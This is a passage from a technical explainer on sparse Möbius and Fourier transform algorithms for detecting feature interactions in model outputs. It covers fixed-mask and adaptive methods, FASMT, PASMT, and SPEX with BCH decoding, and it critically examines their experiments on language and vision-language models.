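| touches both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bin with a single coefficient drops to zero exactly when the extra masked feature belongs to that coefficient's set, and otherwise keeps its value. The bin with value 3 drops to zero for features 2 and 3, so it holds the coefficient of {2,3}. The bin with value 2 drops to zero only for feature 1, so it holds the coefficient of {1}.

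With the pools {1,2} and {4}, both interactions fall in the same bin, which sums to 5. Masking feature 1 as well changes the sum to 3, which is neither 0 nor 5, so the algorithm detects a collision. It then uses peeling, as the Walsh–Hadamard version does, with several different sets of pools.

The test is reliable for bins with two coefficients, the case Kang and colleagues check in their proof, but it can fail for bins with three. For example, an OR of two features has Möbius coefficients +1, +1 and −1 on {1}, {2} and {1,2}. If every pool contains both features or neither, the three coefficients share a bin with sum 1. Masking either feature alone leaves the sum at 1, so the algorithm treats the bin as a constant of 1 and misses both features.

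### Finding the members with fewer masks

With C sets of b pools each and P extra masks, the method takes C·2^b·(P + 1) queries. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with the six-word film review, reduced to its four largest coefficients. Two sets of two pools and six extra masks take 2·2^2·7 = 56 queries, compared with 64 for all possible masks. For 1,000 features and 100 coefficients, three sets of seven pools and 1,000 extra masks take 384,384 queries, the same as in the Walsh–Hadamard version.

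If interactions involve few features, the extra masks can hide groups of features, called pools, instead of single features. For example, the three pools {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,5,6} and {1,3,5} are enough to identify one feature among six. Each feature is in a different combination of pools, so the pattern of positive results identifies it. For interactions with up to d of the n features, known group-testing designs need on the order of d·log n pools. Kang and colleagues decode the results by using a linear program to look for the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every positive pool and none from any negative pool.

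Identifying a set of at most five features among 1,000 takes at least 43 yes-or-no answers, so the same three sets of seven pools would need at least 16,896 queries.

### What the theorems assume

Kang and colleagues prove two results, in which s is the number of nonzero coefficients.

- If the nonzero coefficients are at random positions among all 2^n sets, O(s·n) queries and O(s·n²) time are enough, for s up to about 2^(n/3).
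- If they are at random positions among the sets of at most d features, O(s·d·log n) queries are enough, and the time is s multiplied by a polynomial in n. Here d may grow no faster than about n^0.409.

In both cases, the probability of failure is at most on the order of 1/s, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of large n.

Peeling works only if the bins are evenly filled. A set drawn at random from all 2^n subsets of the features contains any given feature half the time, so the first result uses single features as pools. A set of five features out of 1,000 almost never contains a given feature, so low-order interactions need larger pools.

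The proof of the second result takes these pools from optimal group-testing designs. Such a design identifies an unknown set with only slightly more tests than the number of bits needed to specify it. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so nearly every answer must behave like an independent, fair coin flip. Sorting with a few of these pools therefore spreads the interactions evenly over the bins. The exponent 0.409 is the largest for which group-testing theory guarantees such efficient designs.

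This works only for interactions of about the maximum order. About 99.5% of the sets with at most five of 1,000 features have exactly five, so a random draw almost never gives a single feature or a pair. A pool that includes at least one feature from half of the five-feature sets contains about 13% of the features, so a single feature is in none of the seven pools 38% of the time. If 50 of the 100 coefficients were single-feature effects, about 19 of them would fall into the same one of the 128 bins for each set of pools. This imbalance would appear even if the positions of interactions were uncorrelated. Because models usually have strong single-feature effects, it matters more in practice than the correlation between positions that Kang and colleagues discuss as a limitation.

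### Noise and tests of the fixed-mask algorithm

The noisy version of the algorithm replaces the exact comparison with a threshold. A pool counts as positive if masking it brings the bin's value close to zero, and group-testing methods that tolerate some wrong answers then identify the set of interacting inputs. To check that a bin holds only one coefficient, the algorithm takes pairs of independent random masks and subtracts one result from the other. These differences average to zero, which makes the patterns of different AND interactions nearly orthogonal. Without the subtraction, they would not be.

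The theorem for this version assumes that all nonzero coefficients have the same absolute value, although Kang and colleagues say that a lower bound on the absolute values is enough in practice. The theorem also does not account for the noise amplification described earlier.

The noisy simulation had 500 features and 500 coefficients, and it used 1,000 extra masks, twice as many as single-feature masking would use without noise. Peeling 500 coefficients takes at least about three sets of 256 bins, which would bring the total to about 770,000 queries. That is about six times the number of pairs among 500 features, which is 124,750.

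In noise-free simulations with 1,000 features and 100 coefficients at random positions, the algorithm recovered the function perfectly from roughly 100,000 queries, or 10^−294 percent of the possible masks. Because the positions were random, a typical interaction involved about 500 features. Recovery was not consistently perfect for low-order interactions. Kang and colleagues suggest that group-testing designs may not reach their theoretical efficiency at 1,000 features or fewer.

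Another experiment compared the running time of the Sparse Möbius Transform with those of SHAP-IQ, which estimates interaction scores by sampling, and a LASSO fit over all candidate interactions. The test functions had ten interactions of exactly five features each. Only the Sparse Möbius Transform remained feasible beyond about 100 features.

The tests on real models were much smaller. One model diagnosed breast cancer from a table of measurements, another classified the sentiment of film reviews of 17 to 38 words, and the third answered multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. A LASSO step then refitted the coefficients, so the results show that the algorithm located useful interactions but give little evidence about whether it measured their sizes correctly. Interactions added little on the multiple-choice task, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the answer usually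 being in a single sentence. They describe the algorithms in the published abstract as "conceptualized in an idealized setting".

### Splitting one group at a time

Adaptive algorithms start with all 2^n sets in one group and repeatedly split it into smaller groups. They drop any group whose coefficients sum to zero, assuming they are all zero. The algorithms of Erginbas and colleagues do not assume anything about where the nonzero coefficients lie.

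For the made-up function, the full input gives 5, the sum of all the coefficients. Masking feature 1 gives 3, so the coefficients of the sets without feature 1 sum to 3 and those of the sets with it sum to 2. The table shows the remaining steps, which test one feature at a time and finish one branch before starting the other.

| Group to split | Its sum | Feature tested | Features masked | f | Already found in kept set | Sum without the feature | Sum with the feature |
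|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all sets | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| without 1 | 3 | 4 | 1, 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| without 1 and 4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| with 2, without 1 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **3, so I({2,3}) = 3** |
| with 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| with 1, without 4 | 2 | 2 | 2, 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| with 1, without 2 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | **2, so I({1}) = 2** | 0 |

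The fifth row shows the main difficulty, which is that a mask can exclude all sets that contain a feature but cannot require a set to contain one. The algorithm needs the sum of the coefficients for sets that contain feature 1 but not feature 4. Masking feature 4 gives 5, which also includes the coefficient of {2,3}. The algorithm finished the branch without feature 1 first, so it has already computed that coefficient and can subtract it to get 2.

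Erginbas and colleagues prove that this always works if the algorithm takes the "without" branch first at every split. Any unwanted set in a query's result then belongs to a branch the algorithm has already finished, so each split takes one new query. The example takes eight queries, including the full input, out of 16 possible masks.

### FASMT

With 1,000 features, testing one feature at a time could take 1,000 splits per coefficient. The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (FASMT) instead tests groups of features, using a procedure that Frank Hwang published in 1972. For interactions of up to d features, it works as follows.

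1. Divide the features into d pools of about equal size.
2. Mask a pool. If the interaction survives, move on to the next pool.
3. If it disappears, mask half of the pool to find out which half contains a member, and keep halving until one feature is left.
4. Remove that feature from the pool and test the rest of the pool again.

For an interaction among five of 1,000 features, each pool has 200 features, and eight halvings are enough to find one member of the interaction. Finding all five takes at most 40 halvings and ten pool tests. With 100 coefficients, FASMT needs at most 5,001 queries, including the full input, and usually fewer, because coefficients share the early splits.

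In general, FASMT uses O(s·d·log(n/d)) queries and O((s·d + n)·s·d·log(n/d)) time. Erginbas and colleagues give a counting lower bound of order s·d·log(n/d)/log s, so the number of queries is optimal up to a factor of log s. With the constants from the proof, the lower bound for this example is about 270 queries, and FASMT uses about 19 times as many.

### PASMT

Each mask in FASMT depends on earlier results, so the queries must run one at a time. At one second per query, 5,001 queries take 83 minutes, even on hardware that could run 100 masks at once.

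The Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (PASMT) fixes its pools in advance and splits all the remaining groups with the same pool in each round. It goes breadth first, so it cannot subtract finished branches. Instead, it solves for all the group sums together. With the pools {1} and {2}, the made-up function gives four equations, where V01 is the sum of the sets that touch {2} but not {1}:

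f(0011) = V00 = 0

f(0111) = V00 + V01 = 3

f(1011) = V00 + V10 = 2

f(1111) = V00 + V01 + V10 + V11 = 5

Each equation adds one new unknown, so the algorithm can solve them in order, giving 0, 3, 2 and 0. These are the same bins as in the fixed-mask algorithm, but PASMT drops the empty groups V00 and V11 before the next round, so the number of groups never exceeds the number of nonzero coefficients.

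In its last step, the algorithm identifies each interaction's features from the list of pools that contain at least one of them. This works because the pools form a d-disjunct design, meaning that for any d features and any other feature, some pool contains the other feature and none of the d. A feature therefore belongs to an interaction of at most d features exactly when every pool containing that feature is on the interaction's list.

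A 1964 construction by Kautz and Singleton does this for five features out of 1,000 with 121 pools. With these pools, PASMT would need at most 12,101 queries, in 122 rounds, for 100 coefficients. That takes about two minutes if the hardware can run 100 masks at a time and each round takes one second. In general, the theorem gives O(s·d²·log n) queries in O(d²·log n) rounds, so the number of rounds does not depend on the number of coefficients. The abstract has log(n/d) in place of log n.

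Erginbas and colleagues also describe a hybrid that first uses a smaller fixed design to narrow each interaction to a short list of candidate features, then runs FASMT within each remaining group, partly in parallel. It needs O(s·d·log n) queries in O(d·log n + s·d) rounds.

The table compares the algorithms for 1,000 features, 100 coefficients and interactions of up to five features.

| Algorithm | Queries | Queries in the example | Rounds in the example | Positions of the coefficients |
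|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, any order | O(s·n) | 384,384 | 1 | random among all sets |
| Kang and colleagues, low order | O(s·d·log n) | at least 16,896 | 1 | random among sets of order at most d |
| FASMT | O(s·d·log(n/d)) | at most 5,001 | at most 5,001 | any of order at most d |
| PASMT | O(s·d²·log n) | at most 12,101 | at most 122 | any of order at most d |

The fixed-mask algorithm uses the most queries, but it is the only one that can run them all at once.

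### Tests on hypergraphs

Erginbas and colleagues tested their algorithms on hypergraphs, which are networks whose edges can join more than two vertices. The value function counts the edges that lie entirely inside the kept set of vertices. Each edge is then an AND with coefficient 1, so recovering the coefficients reconstructs the network.

On synthetic hypergraphs, the number of queries grew with n, s and d as the theory predicts. FASMT was also tested on nine electronic circuits and nine networks of chemical reactions in cells.

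| Data | Vertices | Edges | Largest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits (ISCAS-85) | 243 to 3,719 logic gates and inputs | 211 to 3,611 wires | 9 to 17 |
| Metabolic networks (BiGG) | 485 to 1,877 compounds | 29 to 73 reactions | 75 to 331 |

For the largest circuit, s·d·log2(n/d) is about 454,000, while s·n, the order of the number of queries used by an earlier adaptive algorithm from Wendler and colleagues, is 13.4 million. For the largest metabolic network, the two values are about 31,000 and 71,000, so pooling saves much less when interactions are very large. The Fourier basis would be impractical for that network, because a single reaction with 331 compounds has 2^331 Fourier coefficients.

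These networks are realistic in that their edges overlap in ways that random positions would not produce. But all the coefficients are positive and the counts are exact, so the tests do not cover cancellation or noise, the two conditions most likely to cause trouble in a machine-learning model.

### Cancellation

Both adaptive algorithms assume that no nonempty group of nonzero coefficients sums to zero. The proofs need this only for groups whose members have the same results on some list of pool tests. The assumption holds if all coefficients are positive, and with probability 1 if they are drawn from a continuous distribution. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether efficient algorithms can work without this assumption.

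Redundancy violates even the weaker version. If two documents both contain the answer, for example, f is the OR of features 1 and 2. The full input gives 1, and masking document 1 also gives 1, so the coefficients of the sets that contain document 1 sum to zero and the algorithm drops those sets. It then finds a coefficient of 1 on document 2 and returns f = x2, which is wrong when document 1 is the only one kept. At the first split, the sum for a single feature equals the effect of deleting that feature from the full input, so the algorithm discards the feature if another one can replace it.

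Expanding the function in ANDs of masked features doesn't solve the problem, because the terms of an ordinary AND of two features then cancel in the same way.

Pooling can also hide words that affect the score. In the earlier example of two negating words, f = 1 − 2·x2 − 2·x3 + 4·x2·x3. Masking both words leaves the score at 1, so a pool that contains both looks irrelevant, and the algorithm returns a constant. Testing the words separately would find all the coefficients, because masking either one changes the score to −1.

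### Zero tests on real outputs

Real models have many tiny coefficients, so a search with an exact zero test would drop almost nothing and keep splitting. A practical version would need a threshold, but a threshold makes cancellation more likely because large coefficients then only have to cancel approximately.

For example, in the seven-term surrogate for "Her acting never fails to impress", two of the sets that contain "impress" but not "never" have large Möbius coefficients, 3.74 for "impress" alone and −3.88 for "fails" with "impress". These sum to −0.14, so a threshold of 0.2 would discard both, even though each is much larger in magnitude than the full sentence's score of 0.44.

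Errors also spread from one branch to the next, because FASMT subtracts the coefficients it has already found. Suppose it had estimated I({2,3}) as 2.7 instead of 3 in the made-up function. The fifth split would then give 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 for the sets that contain feature 1 but not feature 4, and 2 − 2.3 = −0.3 for the sets that contain both. The algorithm would then search for an interaction between features 1 and 4 that does not exist.

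Erginbas and colleagues assume exact outputs and list robustness to noise as an open question. They suggest building on group-testing methods that tolerate errors, particularly for PASMT, whose pools are fixed in advance. Their experiments do not include a machine-learning model.

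## How does SPEX apply this to language models with a thousand inputs?

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) returns to the Fourier basis and to masks fixed in advance. It keeps the random hashes and the peeling of the sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform but changes the steps that fail on noisy outputs. Kang and colleagues started from *SPRIGHT*, a noise-tolerant transform, and report that it failed on every problem in their study. SPEX takes its shifts from an error-correcting code called a BCH code and uses the size of each measurement as well as its sign. It also tests every coefficient before accepting it and corrects earlier estimates in later rounds.

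The SPEX paper leaves the theoretical analysis to future work. One lemma covers the decoding of a single bin, but no theorem covers the whole algorithm, so the evidence for SPEX comes from experiments.

### What a BCH code does

A BCH code is an error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message, each the XOR of some of the message bits. A message with its check bits is called a valid word. The check bits are chosen so that any two valid words differ in at least 2t + 1 positions, as RF Essentials' *Error Correction* explains. If at most t bits are wrong, the received word is still closer to the right valid word than to any other.

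In SPEX, the message is the unknown interaction, written as n bits with a 1 for each feature in the interaction. Each shift toggles the features that one check bit covers, which reverses the coefficient's sign exactly when that check bit is 1. The decoder can read the check bits from the bins but not the message, so it fills in zeros for the message. Almost all of these zeros are right because an interaction has few features, and the decoder treats the few wrong ones as transmission errors.

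The smallest BCH codes, which correct one error, show how this works. In an example with four features, three shifts toggle the sets {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} respectively.

| Interaction | Check bits | Valid word | Word the decoder receives | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 110 | 1000 110 | 0000 110 | 1 |
| {2} | 101 | 0100 101 | 0000 101 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 110 | 0110 110 | 0000 110 | 2 |
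| {1}, with the first sign wrong | 110 | 1000 110 | 0000 010 | 2 |

The decoder returns the valid word that differs from the received one in at most one position. It identifies {1} and {2} correctly. The pair {2,3} produces the same check bits as {1}, so the decoder returns {1} instead. In the last row, the nearest valid word is all zeros, so the decoder returns the empty set. This code can correct only one error in total, and each member of the interaction counts toward that limit, as does each wrong sign.

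### One allowance for order and noise

SPEX uses a code with t = 5. The lemma of Kang and colleagues states that if the interaction has d members and e signs are wrong, the decoder finds it whenever

d + e ≤ t.

The guarantee covers an interaction when its order plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A single feature can therefore be found with up to four wrong signs, while a fifth-order interaction needs every sign to be right. Interactions of order six or more are not covered even without noise. Kang and colleagues chose five because the large coefficients in their problems usually involved fewer than five features.

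For 93 to 215 features, the code has 40 check bits. The table gives the chance that one bin has few enough wrong signs for the code to correct, if errors are independent.

| Order of the interaction | Wrong signs allowed | Chance if 2% of signs are wrong | Chance if 5% of signs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 68% |
| 4 | 1 | 81% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 45% | 13% |

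With 256 bins and 100 equally large coefficients that together explain half of the output's variance, one would expect an error rate of about 5% if the rest behaves like Gaussian noise. The decoder has more than one chance to recover an interaction, because the interaction also has a bin in each of the other two hashes. Noise still hides high-order interactions first, so if a SPEX surrogate contains few of them, the decoder may have missed some that the model uses.

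Raising t to 6 would allow one more member or one more wrong sign, but for 200 features it would take eight more shifts, or 6,144 more queries.

### The number of queries

SPEX draws three random 0/1 matrices with b = 8 rows each, which gives three hashes of 256 bins. It queries the model on all 256 masks of each hash, once unshifted and once for each shift. For 93 to 215 features, there are 40 shifts, so the total is

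3 × 256 × (40 + 1) = 31,488 queries.

The ranges in the table follow from the total length of the BCH code, which for this type must be 2^m − 1 bits. At length 255, the 40 check bits leave room for 215 features, so a 216th feature requires the next length, 511, which has 45 check bits.

| Features | Shifts | Queries with b = 8 | Queries with b = 6 | Queries with b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 20 | 16,128 | 4,032 | 1,008 |
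| 12–36 | 27 | 21,504 | 5,376 | 1,344 |
| 37–92 | 35 | 27,648 | 6,912 | 1,728 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 31,488 | 7,872 | 1,968 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 35,328 | 8,832 | 2,208 |
| 467–973 | 50 | 39,168 | 9,792 | 2,448 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 43,008 | 10,752 | 2,688 |

The number of queries grows very slowly with the number of features, but it is already large for short inputs. With b = 8, SPEX makes more queries than there are pairs of features for inputs with fewer than 267 features. For 8 to 14 features, the formula gives more queries than there are possible masks, so some masks must repeat. At these sizes, evaluating every mask once would take fewer queries and give the exact spectrum.

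Lowering b by two cuts the number of queries to a quarter but causes more collisions and more noise. Under the ideal conditions of the peeling analysis, at about 0.82 coefficients per bin, three hashes can recover about 628 coefficients with b = 8, 157 with b = 6 and 39 with b = 4. Each time b drops by two, each bin also averages over a quarter as many masks, which doubles the typical size of the noise.

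Kang and colleagues compared the three settings on reviews of 16 to 31 words and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA (prompts of 16 to 31 sentences) and DROP (passages of 32 to 63 words). They report that SPEX often predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs better than linear and second-order methods, even with few samples. Third- and fourth-order regressions often had too few samples for a good fit.

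### Soft decoding

SPEX reads the check bits of a bin by dividing each shifted value by the unshifted one. If one coefficient dominates the bin, each ratio is close to +1 or −1. A ratio near −1 means the shift reversed the sign, so the check bit is 1.

The simplest decoder turns every negative ratio into a 1 and every positive ratio into a 0. It then runs the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard method for decoding BCH codes that finds the positions of the errors algebraically. SPEX therefore doesn't have to search through the trillions of sets of up to five features.

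Every ratio in a bin has the same denominator, the unshifted value, so if noise reverses its sign, all the check bits are wrong. SPEX then has to recover the coefficient from another hash, or from the same bin after removing other coefficients from it.

Rounding the ratios to bits also loses information about how reliable each bit is. For example, the ratios 0.9, −1.1, 0.05 and −0.8 become 0, 1, 0 and 1, but the third bit is very uncertain because 0.05 is close to zero. SPEX uses this information with a soft decoding method called a Chase decoder. The decoder tries bit patterns from most to least likely, flipping the most doubtful bits first, and keeps the first that decodes to a valid result. This can recover an interaction even when the rounded bits contain more errors than the code can correct.

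The ranking treats a ratio far from zero as reliable. This rule is correct if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong for every shift, but it is a heuristic for a language model. Kang and colleagues also note that other soft decoders perform comparably with much less computation.

### Accepting a coefficient

A decoder that tries many patterns will sometimes find an interaction in a bin that contains only noise. With 215 features, a random pattern of 40 check bits has about a 0.8% chance of being within five errors of a valid word. SPEX therefore applies two further tests.

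One test checks that the decoded set belongs to the bin it came from. A random set passes this test about once in 256 times.

The other test measures the correlation between the bin's values over all shifts and the pattern of signs that the decoded set should produce. SPEX accepts the set only if this correlation exceeds 0.9. The paper's formula does not always give 1 for a perfect match, so the software presumably scales the correlation differently.

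If the correlation is scaled so that a perfect match gives 1, the threshold of 0.9 is well placed, because Gaussian noise reaches only about 0.8 on average, even when compared with its own signs. A bin with no coefficient in it therefore rarely passes. A true coefficient reaches 0.9 when the noise in its bin makes at most about 2% of the signs wrong. In noisier bins, SPEX rejects the coefficient even if the decoder has identified the right set, so the 5% column in the earlier table overstates what SPEX would accept.

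Unlike *SPRIGHT*, whose thresholds depend on the variance of the noise, SPEX compares each bin only with itself, so the user does not have to estimate the total size of the small coefficients beforehand.

### Message passing

To estimate the coefficient of an accepted set, SPEX multiplies each of the bin's values by its expected sign and averages the products. The large coefficient has the same sign in every product, so it remains after averaging, while the others in the bin mostly cancel. Averaging over dozens of different shifts works for a deterministic model, unlike repeating queries, which the coded version of *SPRIGHT* does to find a coefficient's sign.

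SPEX can accept a coefficient in up to three bins, one per hash. According to the paper's text, it averages the estimates, although the pseudocode sums them without dividing. SPEX then subtracts the result from all three bins and tries to decode the bins again.

SPEX can correct a coefficient after subtracting it, whereas in the exact version of peeling each subtraction is final. Suppose a coefficient is 1.0, but its three bins give 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 because two of them also contain other coefficients. SPEX subtracts the average, 1.1, from each bin. Once it has found and removed the other coefficients, −0.1 is left in all three bins. If this remainder stands out from the noise, SPEX decodes the same set again and corrects the estimate to 1.0.

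SPEX sets aside a bin that fails to decode or fails the correlation test, and returns to it only if a later subtraction changes it. The process ends when no bins are left to try. Kang and colleagues give the computing time as roughly s·d·n, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of bins is proportional to the number of coefficients. Methods that list every interaction up to order d take time of at least about n^d.

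### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks.

- **Sentiment:** 160 film reviews, in eight groups of 20 by length, with words as features. The model was DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment.
- **HotpotQA:** 100 questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with the sentences of the articles as features. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, stored at reduced (8-bit) precision.
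- **DROP:** 100 questions that require operations such as counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, with the words of the passage as features. The model was the same as for HotpotQA.

The table shows the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input. LIME and the Banzhaf values give one score per feature. The Banzhaf scores come from a linear regression on random masks, and LIME gives more weight to lightly masked inputs. The last column shows the best result among methods that list every interaction up to a fixed order. Faith-Banzhaf, a regression on AND patterns, was the best of these in every row, though Faith-Shap tied with it on the shortest reviews.

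| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | Best enumerating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | – |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | – |
| | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – |
| | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – |
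| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | – |
| | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | – |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
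| | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beat the linear methods in every row. SHAP, whose scores serve a different purpose, had a negative R² in most rows.

Enumerating methods tied with SPEX on the shortest reviews and did slightly better on reviews of 16 to 31 words and on HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 63 sentences. The review results contradict the statement in one of the paper's figure captions that SPEX "uniformly outperforms all baselines" on sentiment. The advantage of SPEX is that it still runs on inputs where the enumerating methods do not.

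Even that advantage is somewhat uncertain for inputs of up to about a hundred features, because the table leaves out a strong competitor, a LASSO fitted directly to all parities up to a given order. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues observe that where this is feasible, it typically predicts better than the AND-based regressions in the table. They suggest that a refined SPEX would choose between this LASSO and the sparse transform according to input size.

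The sentiment results in the paper are slightly inconsistent. For the five longest groups, the table gives SPEX an advantage of 0.12 to 0.21 over the linear methods, but the labels in the corresponding plot range from 0.09 to 0.19. The poster for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning also has the lower numbers. The abstract in the conference proceedings repeats the headline claim of an improvement of up to 20%, which is a difference in R², not a relative gain. Among inputs too long for methods that enumerate interactions, the largest difference in the table is 0.24, on DROP.

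The longest reviews also exceed DistilBERT's limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and the description of the experiments does not mention how they were shortened. If the software cut them off at the limit, more than half of the words in a review of 1,024 to 2,047 words could not have affected the output. Any coefficient involving those words would be exactly zero, which would make the function sparser than its number of features suggests.

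The strongest evidence for inputs of around a thousand features is therefore the last DROP group, where Llama could read every word. SPEX reached 0.55 there and the best linear method 0.48, a small gain that left nearly half of the variance unexplained. The DROP results also rise and fall without a clear trend as the passages get longer, possibly because each group contained only about 20 passages.

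### Running time and removal

On the reviews, SPEX's computing time barely changed as the inputs got longer, while the enumerating methods' time rose steeply. One of these methods, the Shapley-Taylor index, did not finish within 30 minutes on the two question-answering tasks.

For a large model, query time matters more than decoding time. At one second each, 43,008 queries run one after another take nearly 12 hours. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Butler and colleagues later wrote that tens of thousands of model runs can be prohibitive for large models.

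The removal test measures how well a surrogate finds the most important features. The experimenters take the r features whose removal the surrogate predicts will change the output most and mask them in the real model. The score is the size of the resulting change divided by the size of the original output. Kang and colleagues ran this test with three to seven features.

- On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods.
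- On DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 features, it did better than all the other methods.
- On inputs with 64 to 127 features, where only the linear methods could still run, it did better than they did.

On the reviews, the change was often larger than the original output, enough to reverse the predicted sentiment. On DROP and HotpotQA, the scores were between about 0.3% and 1.4% of the original output. Differences between methods at that scale show which method ranks features better, but not that the features it picks matter much to the answer. The scores also can't be compared across tasks, because they depend on where zero lies on the output scale.

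The removal test still complements R², because it hides only a few features, while the random masks behind R² hide about half.

### Human-labelled sentences

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, so Kang and colleagues could check the interactions against something other than the model. They took the ten strongest interactions from each method, computed the share of labelled sentences in each interaction, and averaged the ten shares. They compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, both at third order because every question could be answered from at most three sentences.

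SPEX had the highest score by 6 to 9 percentage points with 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 queries. The scores were about 30% or less. For comparison, if three of 24 sentences have labels, randomly chosen sets would score 12.5% on average.

If two sentences have labels, the score cannot exceed about 77% with interactions of up to three sentences. Only three interactions contain nothing but labelled sentences (each sentence alone and the pair), so the other seven of the top ten must include unlabelled ones.

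More importantly, the score doesn't measure whether a method has found the right interaction. A method that lists each labelled sentence separately gets full marks for those entries, even if it misses that the model's output depends on their combination. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) similarly objects that the human labels form a flat set and so may not be a suitable standard for Boolean interactions. It also notes that although SPEX works with any model, Kang and colleagues tested it on only a handful of datasets.

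Agreement between the labels and the interactions is also weaker evidence than it seems. The labels mark what a person needs to answer the question, but a model may answer correctly in another way, for instance from memory. An explanation that accurately revealed this would score badly.

One example in the paper is more persuasive than the averages. The question is which day of the week a magazine comes out, and it identifies the magazine only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. The prompt has 128 sentences. One says that he was nominated at the TV Choice Awards, another that TV Choice is a weekly magazine, and a third that it goes on sale every Tuesday. The strongest third-order interaction SPEX found is among exactly these three sentences. There are 341,376 possible triples, so chance is not a plausible explanation, though this prompt may have been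 chosen because it worked well.

### The altered trolley problem

SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it can also analyse models whose internals are not public. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, the moral puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto a track with one. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so pulling the lever would achieve nothing, and it might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched yet. The model had to say whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true or false. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

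SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and the last sentence, about stretching, seemed to help the model. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues interpret this interaction as a trace of the original puzzle and suggest that the model may be overfitted to that puzzle.

It is reasonable to suspect that the four words together mislead the model in the full prompt, but the coefficient alone doesn't show this, because the effect there also depends on the other terms. A negative fourth-order parity term lowers the score by the same amount whether the mask keeps all four words, exactly two of them, or none, and raises it when the mask keeps one or three. The coefficient also comes mainly from prompts with about half of their words missing, which hardly resemble the original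 puzzle.

A direct test would be to replace the four words with others that do not recall the famous puzzle and see whether the model answers correctly. Kang and colleagues did something similar with another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was right in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX assigned individual negative effects to many words in the sentence about stretching, although that sentence should make the right answer easier to see. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

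The deletion confirms that the sentence hurts this model's performance, but it doesn't test the interactions that SPEX reported for the same prompt, such as one between "A" and "trolley". Four out of five answers were still wrong. The two models had similar accuracy but different explanations, so a finding about one model's error may not apply to another.

### A dog and a basketball

The other case study used a photograph of a dog with a basketball. The vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B described it as "A dog playing with a basketball," and Kang and colleagues measured the log-probability of this sentence as they blurred parts of the image. SHAP marked both the dog and the ball as important. SPEX also found positive interactions between them: showing both raised the log-probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. It found negative interactions among different parts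 of the dog, a sign of redundancy, since a model can recognise a dog from part of its body.

If the model recognised the dog and the ball independently, the probability of the sentence would be a product of two factors. The dog and the ball would then interact on a plain probability scale, even though the model never combined them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which removes this interaction. The positive interaction that SPEX found on the log scale is therefore evidence that the model does not treat the two objects independently.

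Kang and colleagues go further and suggest that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball. The interaction fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the model had only learned that the word "playing" is likely in captions of pictures with a dog and a ball. Masking a single image can't distinguish these explanations. Photographs that show both objects but no play would be a better test.

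Even for a single sentence, the result can depend on details of the setup. The film review "Her acting never fails to impress" is also the example for the SPEX package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The strongest interactions listed there include −1.505 for "fails" with "to". In the paper's seven-term formula, "to" has a coefficient of −0.01 and doesn't interact with any word. The package reports a different kind of interaction score, but converting the paper's formula to that score couldn't produce an interaction between "fails" and "to". The two examples probably use different classifiers or different ways of masking.

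## Can the number of model calls be cut further?

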